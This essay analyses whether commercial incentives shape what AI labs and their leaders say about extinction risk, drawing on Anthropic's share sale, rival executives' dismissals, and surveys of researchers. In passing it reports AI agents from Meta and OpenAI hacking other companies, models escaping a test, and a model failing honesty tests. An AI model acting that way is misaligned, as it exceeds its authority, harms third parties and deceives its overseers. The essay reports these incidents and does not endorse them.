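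The Pentagon dispute is better evidence that refusing a powerful customer can hurt a lab's business than that talking about extinction can, because it began over uses of its models that Anthropic refused to allow. Besides the supply-chain label, the dispute led Trump to say in February that he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In August a district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. A divided appeals panel upheld the label the following month, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic warned investors that the fight could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

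If Anthropic's reputation in Washington lowered the company's value by 0.1%, its shareholders would lose $1.5bn at the valuation it eventually got, more than 37 times the $40m it gave to Public First Action. A company unworried about catastrophic risk could still accept that loss if it expected to gain more from customers who like its caution, and Anthropic does court business customers by stressing safety.

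### The lawsuit over catastrophic harm

Andrew Moran reported in the Santa Clarita Valley *Signal* that a coalition of advocacy organisations was suing Anthropic and other AI developers, alleging that the companies knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. Moran gives the case one sentence and names neither the groups nor the court, so it is hard to judge how serious a threat the case is.

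A lab that has warned of catastrophe for years has supplied much of the evidence that it acted "knowingly", and the prospectus adds a formal statement to its essays and interviews. Securities law gives Anthropic a reason to admit the danger to investors, but Anthropic also has to worry that other people's lawyers may use the admission against it.

A lawyer who had to satisfy both concerns might well write something like the sentence in the filing. It mentions the danger, so shareholders can't say Anthropic hid it, but presents the danger as conditional on poor safeguards and attributes the worry to a wide range of people. That wording would be equally useful whether a company's leaders were terrified or thought the subject was silly.

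### The sale

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above the $70 to $78 range it had given earlier that month. It sold 980 million shares and raised $81.3bn. The shares opened at $111.50 the next day and closed at $97.17, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Anthropic had also planned a private sale of $26bn in shares that day.

Buyers had known about the existential-risk warning since newspapers reported on the draft in September, and they still wanted more shares than Anthropic was offering at the top of its price range. The warning clearly did not prevent demand, but the $83 share price does not show whether it raised or lowered demand. If nobody at Anthropic had ever mentioned extinction, buyers might have paid $90, which would mean the talk frightened some of them away, or $76, which would mean it convinced them that the technology was important.

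The rise above the range doesn't help to separate these possibilities either. Anthropic chose the range after weeks of headlines about existential risk, so the range already reflected most of whatever effect the warnings had. The price of $83 a share also valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, well below the $2 trillion it was seeking in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Crediting the warnings with the extra $5 would be as unjustified as blaming them for the missing $500bn. Investors had grown more worried about an AI bubble since September, and Nvidia's chief executive had lost his job shortly before the sale.

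The 17% gain on the first day was typical. Companies usually sell their shares a little too cheaply when they go public, and the average first-day gain in the United States since 1980 is a little under 20%, according to Ritter's figures. The gain went to the buyers, whose new shares were worth almost $14bn more at the closing price than Anthropic had received for them.

Investors had an ordinary reason to buy Anthropic's shares, because its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2bn, up from $2.5bn a year earlier. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, thought the shares were worth $92 and named competition and the cost of running the models as the main uncertainties, according to The National. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research worried about models misbehaving, chiefly because it might stop Anthropic from growing. An investor who reasons this way would see the warnings as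 a reason to pay less for the shares.

On the day Anthropic set its price, about 80 technology researchers, executives and academics called the company reckless in what became known as the "misanthropic statement". They were worried about AI's growing ability to build new versions of itself. The signatories included Max Tegmark and the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl. Many investors who bought at $83 had probably placed their orders before they could read the statement, but those who bought on the open market the next day had time to read it and paid more.

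Amodei answered such fears before trading began, saying that Anthropic discussed the risks "because we think they are avoidable" and that avoiding them depended on the people building AI. With investors listening, he emphasized his company's ability to prevent the danger, though he didn't deny that it existed.

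## Companies and leaders that play the danger down

In September 2026, the head of Nvidia told an interviewer there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. A month later, Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could threaten humanity. Both companies profit from the AI boom, since Nvidia makes the chips most labs use to train their models. If money explains why some AI companies talk about extinction, it should also explain why others dismiss the risk.

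### Meta, Nvidia and Mistral

Meta gets most of its money from advertising, which brought in $59.36 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once*. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, has dismissed the danger for years. When an interviewer asked him in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical", as Obsolete notes. In April 2024 he claimed only that nothing the field would work on in the next year came close to an existential risk. On 10 August 2026, he wrote in *The Future is for Everyone* that it was "surprising that the discourse from many developing AI is so filled with doom". The essay appeared days after a Meta model hacked another company, as Chan and Ortutay (2026) pointed out in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*.

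Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until around the end of 2025, called claims of existential risk complete nonsense and warned that they could become a pretext for rules that strengthen powerful companies, according to ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *«Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη θα καθορίζει τον τρόπο που ψηφίζουμε»* (2026).

Jensen Huang, the Nvidia co-founder who gave the 0% figure, takes a similar view. In 2023 he told the New Yorker that he had never worried about AI, because "all it's doing is processing data". On a podcast in January 2026, he complained that talk of the end of the world was scaring people away from investing in AI, including in making it safer (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang says relentless negativity around AI is hurting society*). Hong (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* that by July he was calling the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense".

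Mistral, a French developer, promotes open models and presents itself as an alternative to the big American companies. In February 2026 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said warnings of catastrophe were mostly a calculated distraction from AI's influence on how people think and vote. ABC Color's *Mistral AI alerta de riesgo de concentración en IA* (2026) reported in October that he considered AI ordinary software that its operators can disconnect. He also said some big companies may have an incentive to stress the risks in order to limit competition. Mistral had recently raised €3 billion.

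All three leaders do warn about something. In each case the remedy would help their own company.

| Company | The danger its leader stresses | His remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | A few institutions controlling superintelligence | Give everyone powerful AI, partly through open models |
| Nvidia | Fear that drives away investment | Build AI as fast as safety allows |
| Mistral | Two or three companies controlling AI, and Europe depending on American ones | Build European models |

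### If fear sells AI, why doesn't everyone use it?

Obsolete argued that more technology leaders would talk about extinction if doing so were profitable. Instead, Microsoft's Satya Nadella said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up", and Amazon's Jeff Bezos had called fear of an AI overlord "overhyped". Meta and Mistral are better examples because they train general models and compete with the labs that give the warnings. Both have had years to notice whether such warnings are good for business and could easily have copied them, but neither has.

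Warning about AI risk may be profitable only for a company that sells itself as the careful one, so the fact that other companies play the danger down doesn't show that warnings are bad for business. Volvo, for example, built its name on safety while other carmakers advertised speed or price.

Suppose five labs share 100 customers, 30 of whom want the most careful supplier. If no lab stresses the danger, each gets 20 customers. If one does, it wins all 30 cautious customers and the other four split the remaining 70, or 17.5 each. A second lab that copied the warning would split the 30 with the first and drop to 15, so only one lab has a reason to give the warning.

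Meta and Mistral play down extinction risk, which is good evidence that talking about extinction doesn't help sell AI in general, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't help sell Claude. Warnings could still win customers for a lab that wants to look more careful than its rivals. That theory doesn't easily explain why the heads of three leading labs signed the same extinction statement in 2023. In the example, if all three labs gave the warning, each would get ten customers, half of what it would get if they all kept quiet. The theory explains Anthropic's warnings far better than OpenAI's or Musk's.

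Carmakers that advertise safety don't tell buyers that their cars might kill everyone. In his June 2026 post *Dear AI Companies*, the Georgetown computer scientist Cal Newport imagines Ford publishing a glossy report warning that its trucks may burst into flames, and adding that Ford can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. Newport is attacking the labs' cynicism, but no carmaker would expect to sell trucks that way, which is a reason to doubt that the labs' warnings are only advertising.

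All three companies that play the danger down use safety as a selling point without mentioning extinction. Zuckerberg argued in September that trust and alignment were becoming the capabilities that would set AI models apart (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). Later that month, Nvidia launched a system for restraining AI agents and said it could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Mensch wanted companies to concentrate on containing and monitoring their agents. Customers worried about accidents would probably find any of these pitches more attractive than an admission that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence.

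### Reassurance can pay too

Huang told CBS News that the people warning of doom "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", then added that he didn't know what their motives were (Hong (2026), *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). He inferred a hidden motive from conduct that made no sense to him. Zuckerberg likewise wrote that he couldn't understand why anyone who expected AI to eliminate most jobs would rush to build it. The labs have given reasons, such as the fear of leaving AI development to careless rivals. Those reasons may be bad, but they aren't necessarily a cover for other motives.

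Huang's motives are easier to identify. Meta's capital spending was $31.08 billion in the second quarter of 2026. If fear of AI led Meta alone to cut that by 10%, its suppliers, including Nvidia, would lose about $3 billion a quarter. Nvidia also wants to sell chips to China. Anthropic has argued for tighter limits on those sales, and the case for such limits is stronger when AI seems more dangerous.

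Nvidia can profit from worries about rogue AI agents, as long as developers keep building them. As Hong points out, more spending on protection against rogue agents would also increase demand for chips, and part of Nvidia's new safety system runs on the company's own processors.

Huang could still be right, but his 0% deserves at least as much suspicion as Amodei's 25%. It is also a very strong claim, because it requires certainty that disaster is impossible, whereas someone can estimate 10% while being unsure about almost everything. Huang's figure covered only 2030, which makes it easier to defend, but in July he had dismissed the whole idea.

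Developers of open models have a different reason to play the danger down. They can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, so admitting that it might become catastrophic would make their business look reckless. Zuckerberg's views on this have changed along with Meta's plans. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that in July 2025 he cited the risks of superintelligence as a reason to be careful about which models to release openly. Meta then for a period offered its models only through its own servers. By August 2026 it was opening a new model, Muse Glimmer, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), and he was writing that the most dangerous scenario was one in which leading labs trained powerful models and kept them to themselves.

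He may simply have changed his mind, and the essay didn't play down every danger. He wanted "additional humility" about biological and chemical weapons because history offers so little guidance. But he also claimed that delaying American models by even a month could add significant risk to American leadership, a belief that suited his interests because he was about to release some.

Playing down a rival's model can also make a company look more competitive. Mensch told a French inquiry that Mistral's models could find the same vulnerabilities as Claude Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France*. That claim makes Mythos Preview seem less exceptional and implies that Mistral has kept up. Mensch has also become more interested in powerful AI as Mistral has grown. In 2024, he didn't believe in artificial general intelligence, according to Al-Sibai's *Mistral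 CEO Says AI Companies Are Trying to Build God*. Two years later, he was arguing that Europe must develop it for its own security, and his co-founder Guillaume Lample expected it very soon (tportal's *Šef europskog AI diva proturječi Papi*).

LeCun is the best evidence that a calm view can be sincere. In October 2026, months after leaving Meta, he still had "zero concerns" about extinction and called Amodei "deluded" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Meta's interests can't explain that. But he now runs AMI Labs, which is pursuing a different approach from today's language models, so he still gains if people think those models are a dead end.

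Defenders of the worried leaders use the same kind of evidence. Semafor's *View* points out that many senior AI figures were already concerned by 2019, before the industry had much to sell. Zuckerberg's "more hysterical" remark dates from 2016. Opinions people held before there was much money to be made from AI are more likely to be sincere, whether worried or dismissive, but they are no more likely to be true.

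### Altman's changes of tone

Sam Altman is more useful than any of these people for testing what moves a leader's tone, because his has moved so much.

| When | What Altman said | OpenAI's situation |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity; AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" | Not yet founded, then a new nonprofit |
| May 2023 | Asked the Senate for licences and signed the extinction statement | ChatGPT was six months old |
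| November 2023 | "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct" | Growing quickly |
| September 2024 | Left extinction out of an essay on AI's future | Raising money; had just opposed SB 1047 |
| May 2025 | Wanted regulation that "does not slow us down" | Negotiating a restructuring with two state attorneys general |
| September 2026 | Agreed that labs needed to "pace the frontier" | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face; seeking at least $30 billion |

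Up to 2025 this fits the deflation claim, though some of the contrast is weaker than it looks. He could sign a statement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority and, six months later, expect that extinction wouldn't happen, without contradicting himself. The line about the end of the world also continued with a promise of great companies in the meantime, so it may have been partly a joke.

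Fundraising alone doesn't explain Altman's 2026 statements. If the need for money made him reassuring, he should have been most reassuring that September, when OpenAI was making heavy losses and needed investors more than ever. If warnings of danger help raise money, he had no reason to leave them out in September 2024, when OpenAI was also raising billions.

OpenAI's legal position explains more. After its agents had broken into other companies, OpenAI faced possible lawsuits and new rules, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, would have found it hard to dismiss loss of control as science fiction. In 2025 the company's legal and commercial incentives had conflicted. The attorneys general were supposed to protect OpenAI's charitable mission, which gave Altman a reason to stress safety, but he stressed speed to senators.

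New evidence explains the change in 2026 about as well. A sincere person who learned that his own models had escaped from a test would become more worried. But the attack changed both the evidence and OpenAI's legal exposure at once, so outsiders can't separate their effects. The earlier softening is harder to explain by evidence. ChatGPT mostly did what its users wanted, which may have reassured Altman, but Obsolete objects that this reveals little about whether anyone could control a superintelligence.

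Altman's messages also suited his audiences. He asked a Democratic-controlled Senate for licensing, and a Republican-controlled one not to slow him down. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, he argued that labs in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, according to *Arthur Mensch, PDG de Mistral AI, accuse les grandes entreprises mondiales*. I think his record supports the deflation claim for 2023 to 2025, but provides little evidence about 2026.

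### Musk before and after xAI

Elon Musk's estimates of the danger have changed much less. He had warned about AI for years before founding xAI in 2023, and afterwards he kept his high estimate and backed SB 1047.

His requests to the labs did change, though the risk he stated doesn't reflect it. In March 2023 he signed the letter calling for a halt to training, but by September 2026 he was suggesting only that companies hold new capabilities back from the public.

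Elon Musk was not a neutral observer even before xAI. He had co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, and he registered xAI the same month he signed the letter calling for a pause. A pause would have given a new company time to catch up. That motive could explain why he wanted one in 2023, but not why he was already warning about AI a decade ago.

### Did labs soften their language before selling shares?

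*AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (The State of AI, June 2026) claimed that the labs were quietly toning down their warnings as share sales approached. It argued that fear had attracted attention and money when the labs were young, but puts off a corporate buyer "whose entire job is to not get fired for choosing a reckless vendor". If so, labs would overstate the danger in their early years and understate it later.

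The reasoning is plausible, but the reporting behind it is weak and includes no first-hand source. The headline attributes the pressure to bankers, yet the article names no banker, investor, founder or document. According to the article, Newport reported that investors had asked founders, off the record, to stop terrifying customers. It gives no other source for the pressure. Newport's post that month, which summarises his New York Times op-ed on the subject, doesn't mention such a request. Even if he made the claim elsewhere, it would be a second-hand account of private conversations between unnamed people.

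Newport's post suggests the opposite, since he wrote it because the labs had not softened their language. He called a report on self-improving AI the last straw. Anthropic had published that report earlier in June, the same month it filed confidentially to go public. Amodei then called for a slowdown in September, two months before the shares began trading.

The prospectus is better evidence of softening, because Anthropic described the danger more mildly there than its own staff had on X. But its lawyers had their own reasons to write that way, regardless of what any banker wanted.

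## Which way the incentives point for leaders, researchers and safety teams

Huang, Zuckerberg and Altman speak as heads of companies. Outsiders also hear about catastrophic risk from a lab's researchers, safety teams, lawyers and former employees, who answer to different people and have different things to lose.

| Role | Main incentives | Direction of the pressure | Main audience | Case that best shows it |
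|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Raise money, win customers, avoid bans | Up for AI in general, down for the model on sale | Investors, customers, lawmakers | Anthropic stressed the danger of Mythos Preview in April 2026 and disputed the danger of Fable 5 in June |
| Researchers who build models | Shares, pride in their work, good relations with colleagues | Up for how powerful the work is, down for whether it should stop | Colleagues, sometimes the public | 267 people signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI without giving their names |
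| Safety teams | Finding a danger brings influence but delays a launch | Mixed | Managers, readers of system cards | METR agreed that Anthropic's risk was low but concluded that its public report understated how fast its research was accelerating |
| Legal and policy staff | Avoid lawsuits, keep rules light or favourable | Up in a prospectus, down in letters about bills | Investors, lawmakers | Anthropic's prospectus and OpenAI's letter against SB 1047 |
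| People who have left | Keep their equity, or gain attention and new work | Down while the lab can punish them, up afterwards | Press, public, lawmakers | OpenAI's exit agreements, then Coxon's resignation |

For legal and policy staff, the incentive to disclose or omit risks depends on the document. A company's lawyers include dangers in a prospectus because they fear lawsuits, but its lobbyists, who fear new rules, have a reason to leave those dangers out of a letter, and the same executive may approve both documents.

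The evidence is thinnest for researchers who build models. Staff of every kind signed the pacing letter, so many of the anonymous signatures may belong to people who don't build models. Coxon built models, but he spoke on the day he left.

The employees who do speak are also an unusual group. After Coxon resigned, the non-profit Palisade Research filmed interviews with 22 people and published 12 of the interviews, all with current or former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One was with Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the chance of extinction at about 50%. According to SMARTmania, Palisade approached people through its own contacts, most of those who agreed had something they wanted to say, and safety staff were overrepresented.

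### Rewards for alarm and for reassurance

Andrew Ng's 2024 Halloween letter in The Batch, *The Psychology of AI Doom*, lists what people can gain by frightening others about AI. The left column below summarises his list. For each item, the right column gives a matching reason to play the danger down, based mostly on the cases in earlier sections.

| Ng's reasons to raise the alarm | Matching reasons to reassure |
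|---|---|
| Persuade governments to burden competitors | Persuade governments not to burden your own company |
| Interest investors in a technology that sounds powerful | Convince investors that no ban or lawsuit is coming |
| Get attention cheaply | Seem sensible to officials and customers |
| Play the saviour who offers safe AI or a protective law | Play the liberator who gives everyone powerful AI |
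| Build a business that helps others comply with new rules | Sell chips or services to companies that nobody restricts |
| Win more praise with each stronger warning | Win colleagues' thanks for clearing a launch |
| Stay consistent with past warnings | Stay consistent with past dismissals |

For every reward for raising alarm, there is also a reward for downplaying risk, so we can't determine the direction of the overall bias just by listing motives. We would need to know how large each reward is, and that varies from person to person. For example, the founder of a compliance business has a reason to welcome strict rules that an engineer at OpenAI doesn't have.

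Ng's last two items don't require anyone to lie. He says he has seen people begin with mild statements, receive attention or praise, and become more alarmist over time, and that they then feel bound to stand by what they said before. He names nobody, so outsiders can't check the examples, but the process is plausible and would affect sceptics too. It also weakens the common argument that people who have held a view for years must be sincere. Musk's warnings and Zuckerberg's dismissals both go back about a decade, which may reflect conviction or a reluctance to back down.

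Ng acknowledged that an individual's motives are hard to guess, and disclosed that he strongly favours open source. But in trying to explain why well-informed people worry about "unrealistic dangers", he assumed that they are wrong. If the danger is real, their knowledge of AI may be enough to explain their worry. Anyone who attributes Huang's calm to his chip sales makes the same mistake unless they have first shown that he should be worried.

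### Saying what pays and believing what pays

Money can lead people to say something they don't believe, or it can change what they believe. Suppose a researcher would put the risk at 20% if she had no stake in the answer. She is lying if she still believes 20% but tells the public 5%, whereas she can say 5% honestly if her shares and friendships have led her to believe it.

Concealed risk estimates and biased ones need different remedies. Anonymous surveys and legal protection for whistleblowers could reveal that an employee privately puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%, but they wouldn't correct a sincere estimate of 5% that financial incentives have biased. Checking whether people make sacrifices for their stated beliefs doesn't help with that bias either, because people will make sacrifices for beliefs that money has influenced.

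*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments on how interests affect judgement. In the legal experiments, researchers randomly made people plaintiffs or defendants in a dispute and had them read extensive material about the case. People tended to see terms that favoured their own side as fair, which made it harder to settle. Babcock and Loewenstein attributed this bias to people giving more weight to the evidence that suited them. They also found signs of the bias in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

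Random assignment meant that the participants had not chosen a side they already agreed with, so their role must have caused the difference. A similar difference between lab staff and outsiders would be much harder to interpret, because nobody assigns researchers to labs at random.

The experiments also concerned fairness rather than the probability of an unprecedented disaster. Lab staff may be more biased than the participants, because they have more money at stake and no court will tell them whether they were right. They may also be less biased, because they would die in the catastrophe too. But that incentive is weaker than it seems, because one engineer's opinion barely changes humanity's chance of survival and can determine whether she keeps a very well-paid job.

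People at a lab can find it convenient to believe that AI is dangerous. According to Yeni Akit's *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı*, Daniel Kokotajlo says that senior people at the labs see themselves as the good side and believe that things would be worse if they stopped. That belief makes sense only if AI is dangerous in other people's hands. A self-serving lab employee could therefore overestimate the danger from rivals, underestimate the danger from her own lab, and end up with a high p(doom).

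Irving made a related criticism: he thinks companies exaggerate how far the race is purely a coordination problem, since any of them could stop on its own. Irving and Kokotajlo have both left labs, and Kokotajlo is describing other people's thoughts. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says he would leave if he didn't think his work reduced the risk. That gives him a reason to keep believing it does, but doesn't show that he is mistaken.

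Babcock and Loewenstein found that correcting for self-serving bias could reduce the number of failed negotiations. A lab could try something similar by having staff write the strongest case against a release before they rate the model, or by letting people who own no shares decide. We don't know how well either would work for AI risk.

### What surveys show about employers

Anonymous surveys are a reasonable way to look for a difference in belief, because people can't win a customer or lose a job over an anonymous answer. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) made the largest comparison in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they contacted researchers who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. They offered $50 and described the survey vaguely, so that people with strong views about AI risk wouldn't be more likely to answer. They received 2,778 responses,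 a response rate of 15%.

In one survey, researchers in industry and academia gave the same median estimate, 5%, for the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

| Median probability | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% |

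Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful about the good outcomes and no more or less worried about the worst one. This is some evidence that working for a company does not greatly change what AI researchers believe about extinction.

However, "industry" covers far more than the frontier labs. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the survey team thought the next round, from December 2024, probably included too few researchers from frontier labs, because those companies had been publishing less at the venues the survey relied on. The survey is therefore most likely to miss the people whose incentives matter most to this question.

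Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the wording of the extinction question and the survey group's links to effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as an existential threat. A leading question could make the 5% too high, but it would probably raise the answers from industry and academia by similar amounts, so this objection is weaker against the comparison between the two groups.

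A much smaller survey separated people by employer. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. He published the 44 replies in *Existential risk from AI survey results*. One question was how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them wanted.

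The median answer was 70% at MIRI, 26% at OpenAI, and 26% among everyone outside MIRI who named an employer, including the OpenAI staff. OpenAI staff therefore don't stand out as especially calm or alarmed. But the groups were tiny (only five people were from MIRI), nobody named DeepMind as their employer, and ChatGPT did not yet exist. "Drastically worse" also includes futures in which humanity survives.

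Bensinger suggested that people might give lower figures in public because calling a risk unlikely but worth attention makes them sound like sober scientists, while calling it likely makes them sound like doomsday prophets. One commenter admitted giving uncharacteristically low estimates of how soon powerful AI would arrive when talking to people who might be put off. Jacob Coxon made a similar claim about executives in the post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). But another commenter pointed out that three earlier anonymous surveys had produced lower estimates than Bensinger's, so anonymity doesn't reliably lead people to give higher estimates.

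### Recruitment by prior belief

MIRI has no AI product to sell, yet its staff gave a much higher estimate of the risk than OpenAI's staff did. The most likely explanation is that MIRI attracts people who already expect disaster. Talks on AI risk attract such people too. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who came to a talk at Harvard gave a median estimate of 50% before it started. That is ten times the median among the AI researchers in 2023, although the questions were not identical.

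Knowledge of AI safety may also affect people's risk estimates. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field found that the AI experts least familiar with safety concepts were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may have persuaded the others, or people who were already worried may have been more likely to study them.

Grace and colleagues raise the same difficulty about their own results. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought little about it. They also report that 71% of people who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. That conflicts with the 5% median they report elsewhere for people who had thought more, so the 9% is a safer guide.

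*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of a different selection effect, in which expert surveys attract too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. These researchers don't necessarily think AI is safe, since they may also fear how powerful it will become.

Selection and pressure can also cancel each other out. Suppose half of all AI researchers put the risk at 20% and half put it at 2%, for an average of 11%. If a lab draws 80% of its staff from the worried half, its average will be 16.4% before any pressure. If working there then lowers everyone's estimate by a third, the average falls to 10.9%. A survey would show almost no difference between the lab and the rest of the field, even though the lab had attracted worried people and then made them less worried.

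To separate these effects, researchers would have to survey the same people before, during and after their time at a lab. None of these surveys did that, so they don't reliably measure how working at a frontier lab changes someone's estimate.

### Large claims about AI, small claims about the product

Comparing the roles suggests that commercial pressure may push labs in both directions, towards making large claims about AI in general and playing down the danger of their own current products.

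A warning about AI in general can cost a lab less than an admission that its own model is unsafe, because its rivals share the cost of the warning. Suppose the warning leads to a law that costs the industry $1bn. A lab with a quarter of the industry's sales might lose $250m. If the lab instead admits that its own model is unsafe and loses $1bn of sales, it bears the whole loss, and its rivals may gain the customers.

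General claims are also harder to refute. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, consider what might follow if AI began improving AI at an ever faster rate. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that some systems can already propose and test changes to themselves, but that this doesn't by itself demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration. Testing a product on sale today can't settle whether such an acceleration will happen. However, Hinton, Bengio and several other academics also co-wrote Chan and Winter's paper, so people don't need a lab's incentives to make claims of this kind.

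Several cases fit a pattern in which labs accept talk of the dangers of AI in general more readily than criticism of their own company or products. Lab leaders signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, but OpenAI had earlier told EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk. OpenAI's exit agreements punished former employees for criticizing the company but not for making predictions about AI. Dario Amodei put the chance of a very bad future at 25%, while his company, Anthropic, rated its own models as low risk.

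Other cases don't fit this pattern. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because of what that particular model might do, and it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" just before selling it. Anthropic's prospectus listed misbehaviour by its own models as its first risk. OpenAI's letter on SB 1047 made only modest claims about the technology, and Meta, Nvidia and Mistral make only modest claims about extinction.

The pattern fits the examples better if we separate how capable a model is from how likely its safeguards are to fail. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described their newest models as dangerously capable while defending the safeguards on the versions they sold. OpenAI's earlier warning about GPT-2 was also about what the model could do. When the labs admitted that their safeguards had failed, it was usually after an incident or in a document with legal consequences.

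Even this version has exceptions. Anthropic's August report understated how fast its models were speeding up research, which made the technology seem less powerful. Hubinger, giving a personal view, made his employer look bad by saying it had no plan for controlling a superintelligence. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed honesty tests.

A sincere person could also produce the main pattern, since the risk may really grow with each generation of models. The best evidence of bias would be independent tests showing that a current model was much more dangerous than its maker had reported. METR looked closely at Anthropic and agreed that the risk was low. The pattern appears in several cases, but that doesn't show that money caused it.

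### Do warnings make a product more attractive?

The claim that commercial incentives make labs overstate risk depends heavily on the idea that danger makes a product seem powerful. An experiment could test this directly, but a search found none on whether danger warnings make an AI product seem more powerful or appealing.

After the Harvard talk, the audience's median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, so a warning can make people more worried, at least when they have chosen to hear it. Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction headlines slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm. These are the closest studies, but neither measured whether anyone would pay more for Claude. People who believe that AI could kill everyone may still doubt that it can do ordinary work such as accounting.

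Some evidence suggests that withholding a model can impress informed observers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, some forecasters who expected early government restrictions saw Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos as evidence that dangerous abilities had arrived. Others argued that voluntary restraint could replace government action. Either reaction might benefit Anthropic, but the forecasters were predicting policy rather than choosing software, and they may also have seen the independent test results.

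A better study would give business buyers the same description of a model but randomly vary the warning. Some buyers would read that future AI might cause extinction, some would read that this model might evade its safeguards, and some would see no warning. They would then rate the model's ability and say how much they would pay for it. If the general warning raised that price and the specific one lowered it, critics would have much better evidence than they have now that commercial incentives favor general warnings and discourage specific ones.

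### From first investors to public shareholders

A new lab needs money and scarce researchers, and both are easier to attract if people believe the technology will be enormously powerful. As the lab grows, it has more customers and officials to reassure, so we expect the pressure on it to shift from raising alarm towards reassuring people.

Altman's record up to 2025 fits this fairly well. He might also have become calmer because the evidence became more reassuring, but researchers in general became no calmer during a period when he did. Between the surveys of late 2023 and late 2024, their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 5% to 10%. The change was smaller than this suggests, since the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Many people answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their minds. Still,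 the lack of a decline is modest evidence that something besides the technical evidence affected Altman's tone.

Anthropic fits this pattern less well, because Amodei gave some of his strongest warnings when the company had tens of billions of dollars in revenue. Google DeepMind's leaders signed the extinction statement nine years after Google bought DeepMind. Both labs still had to keep researchers who were worried about extinction, and a leader who mocked that worry might lose them.

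The labs also still need to raise capital. In September 2026 OpenAI was seeking at least $30bn, more than four times its revenue in the second quarter. Anthropic raised $81.3bn in its share sale, well over twice its revenue for the first nine months of the year. If warnings help labs raise money, the incentive to issue them was larger in 2026 than when the labs were young, even though they had far more customers to reassure.

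Going public gives a company a legal reason to mention dangers, but its shareholders can punish it for delaying a product. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models only eleven days after it was listed, which is too soon to tell how its new shareholders will change what it says.
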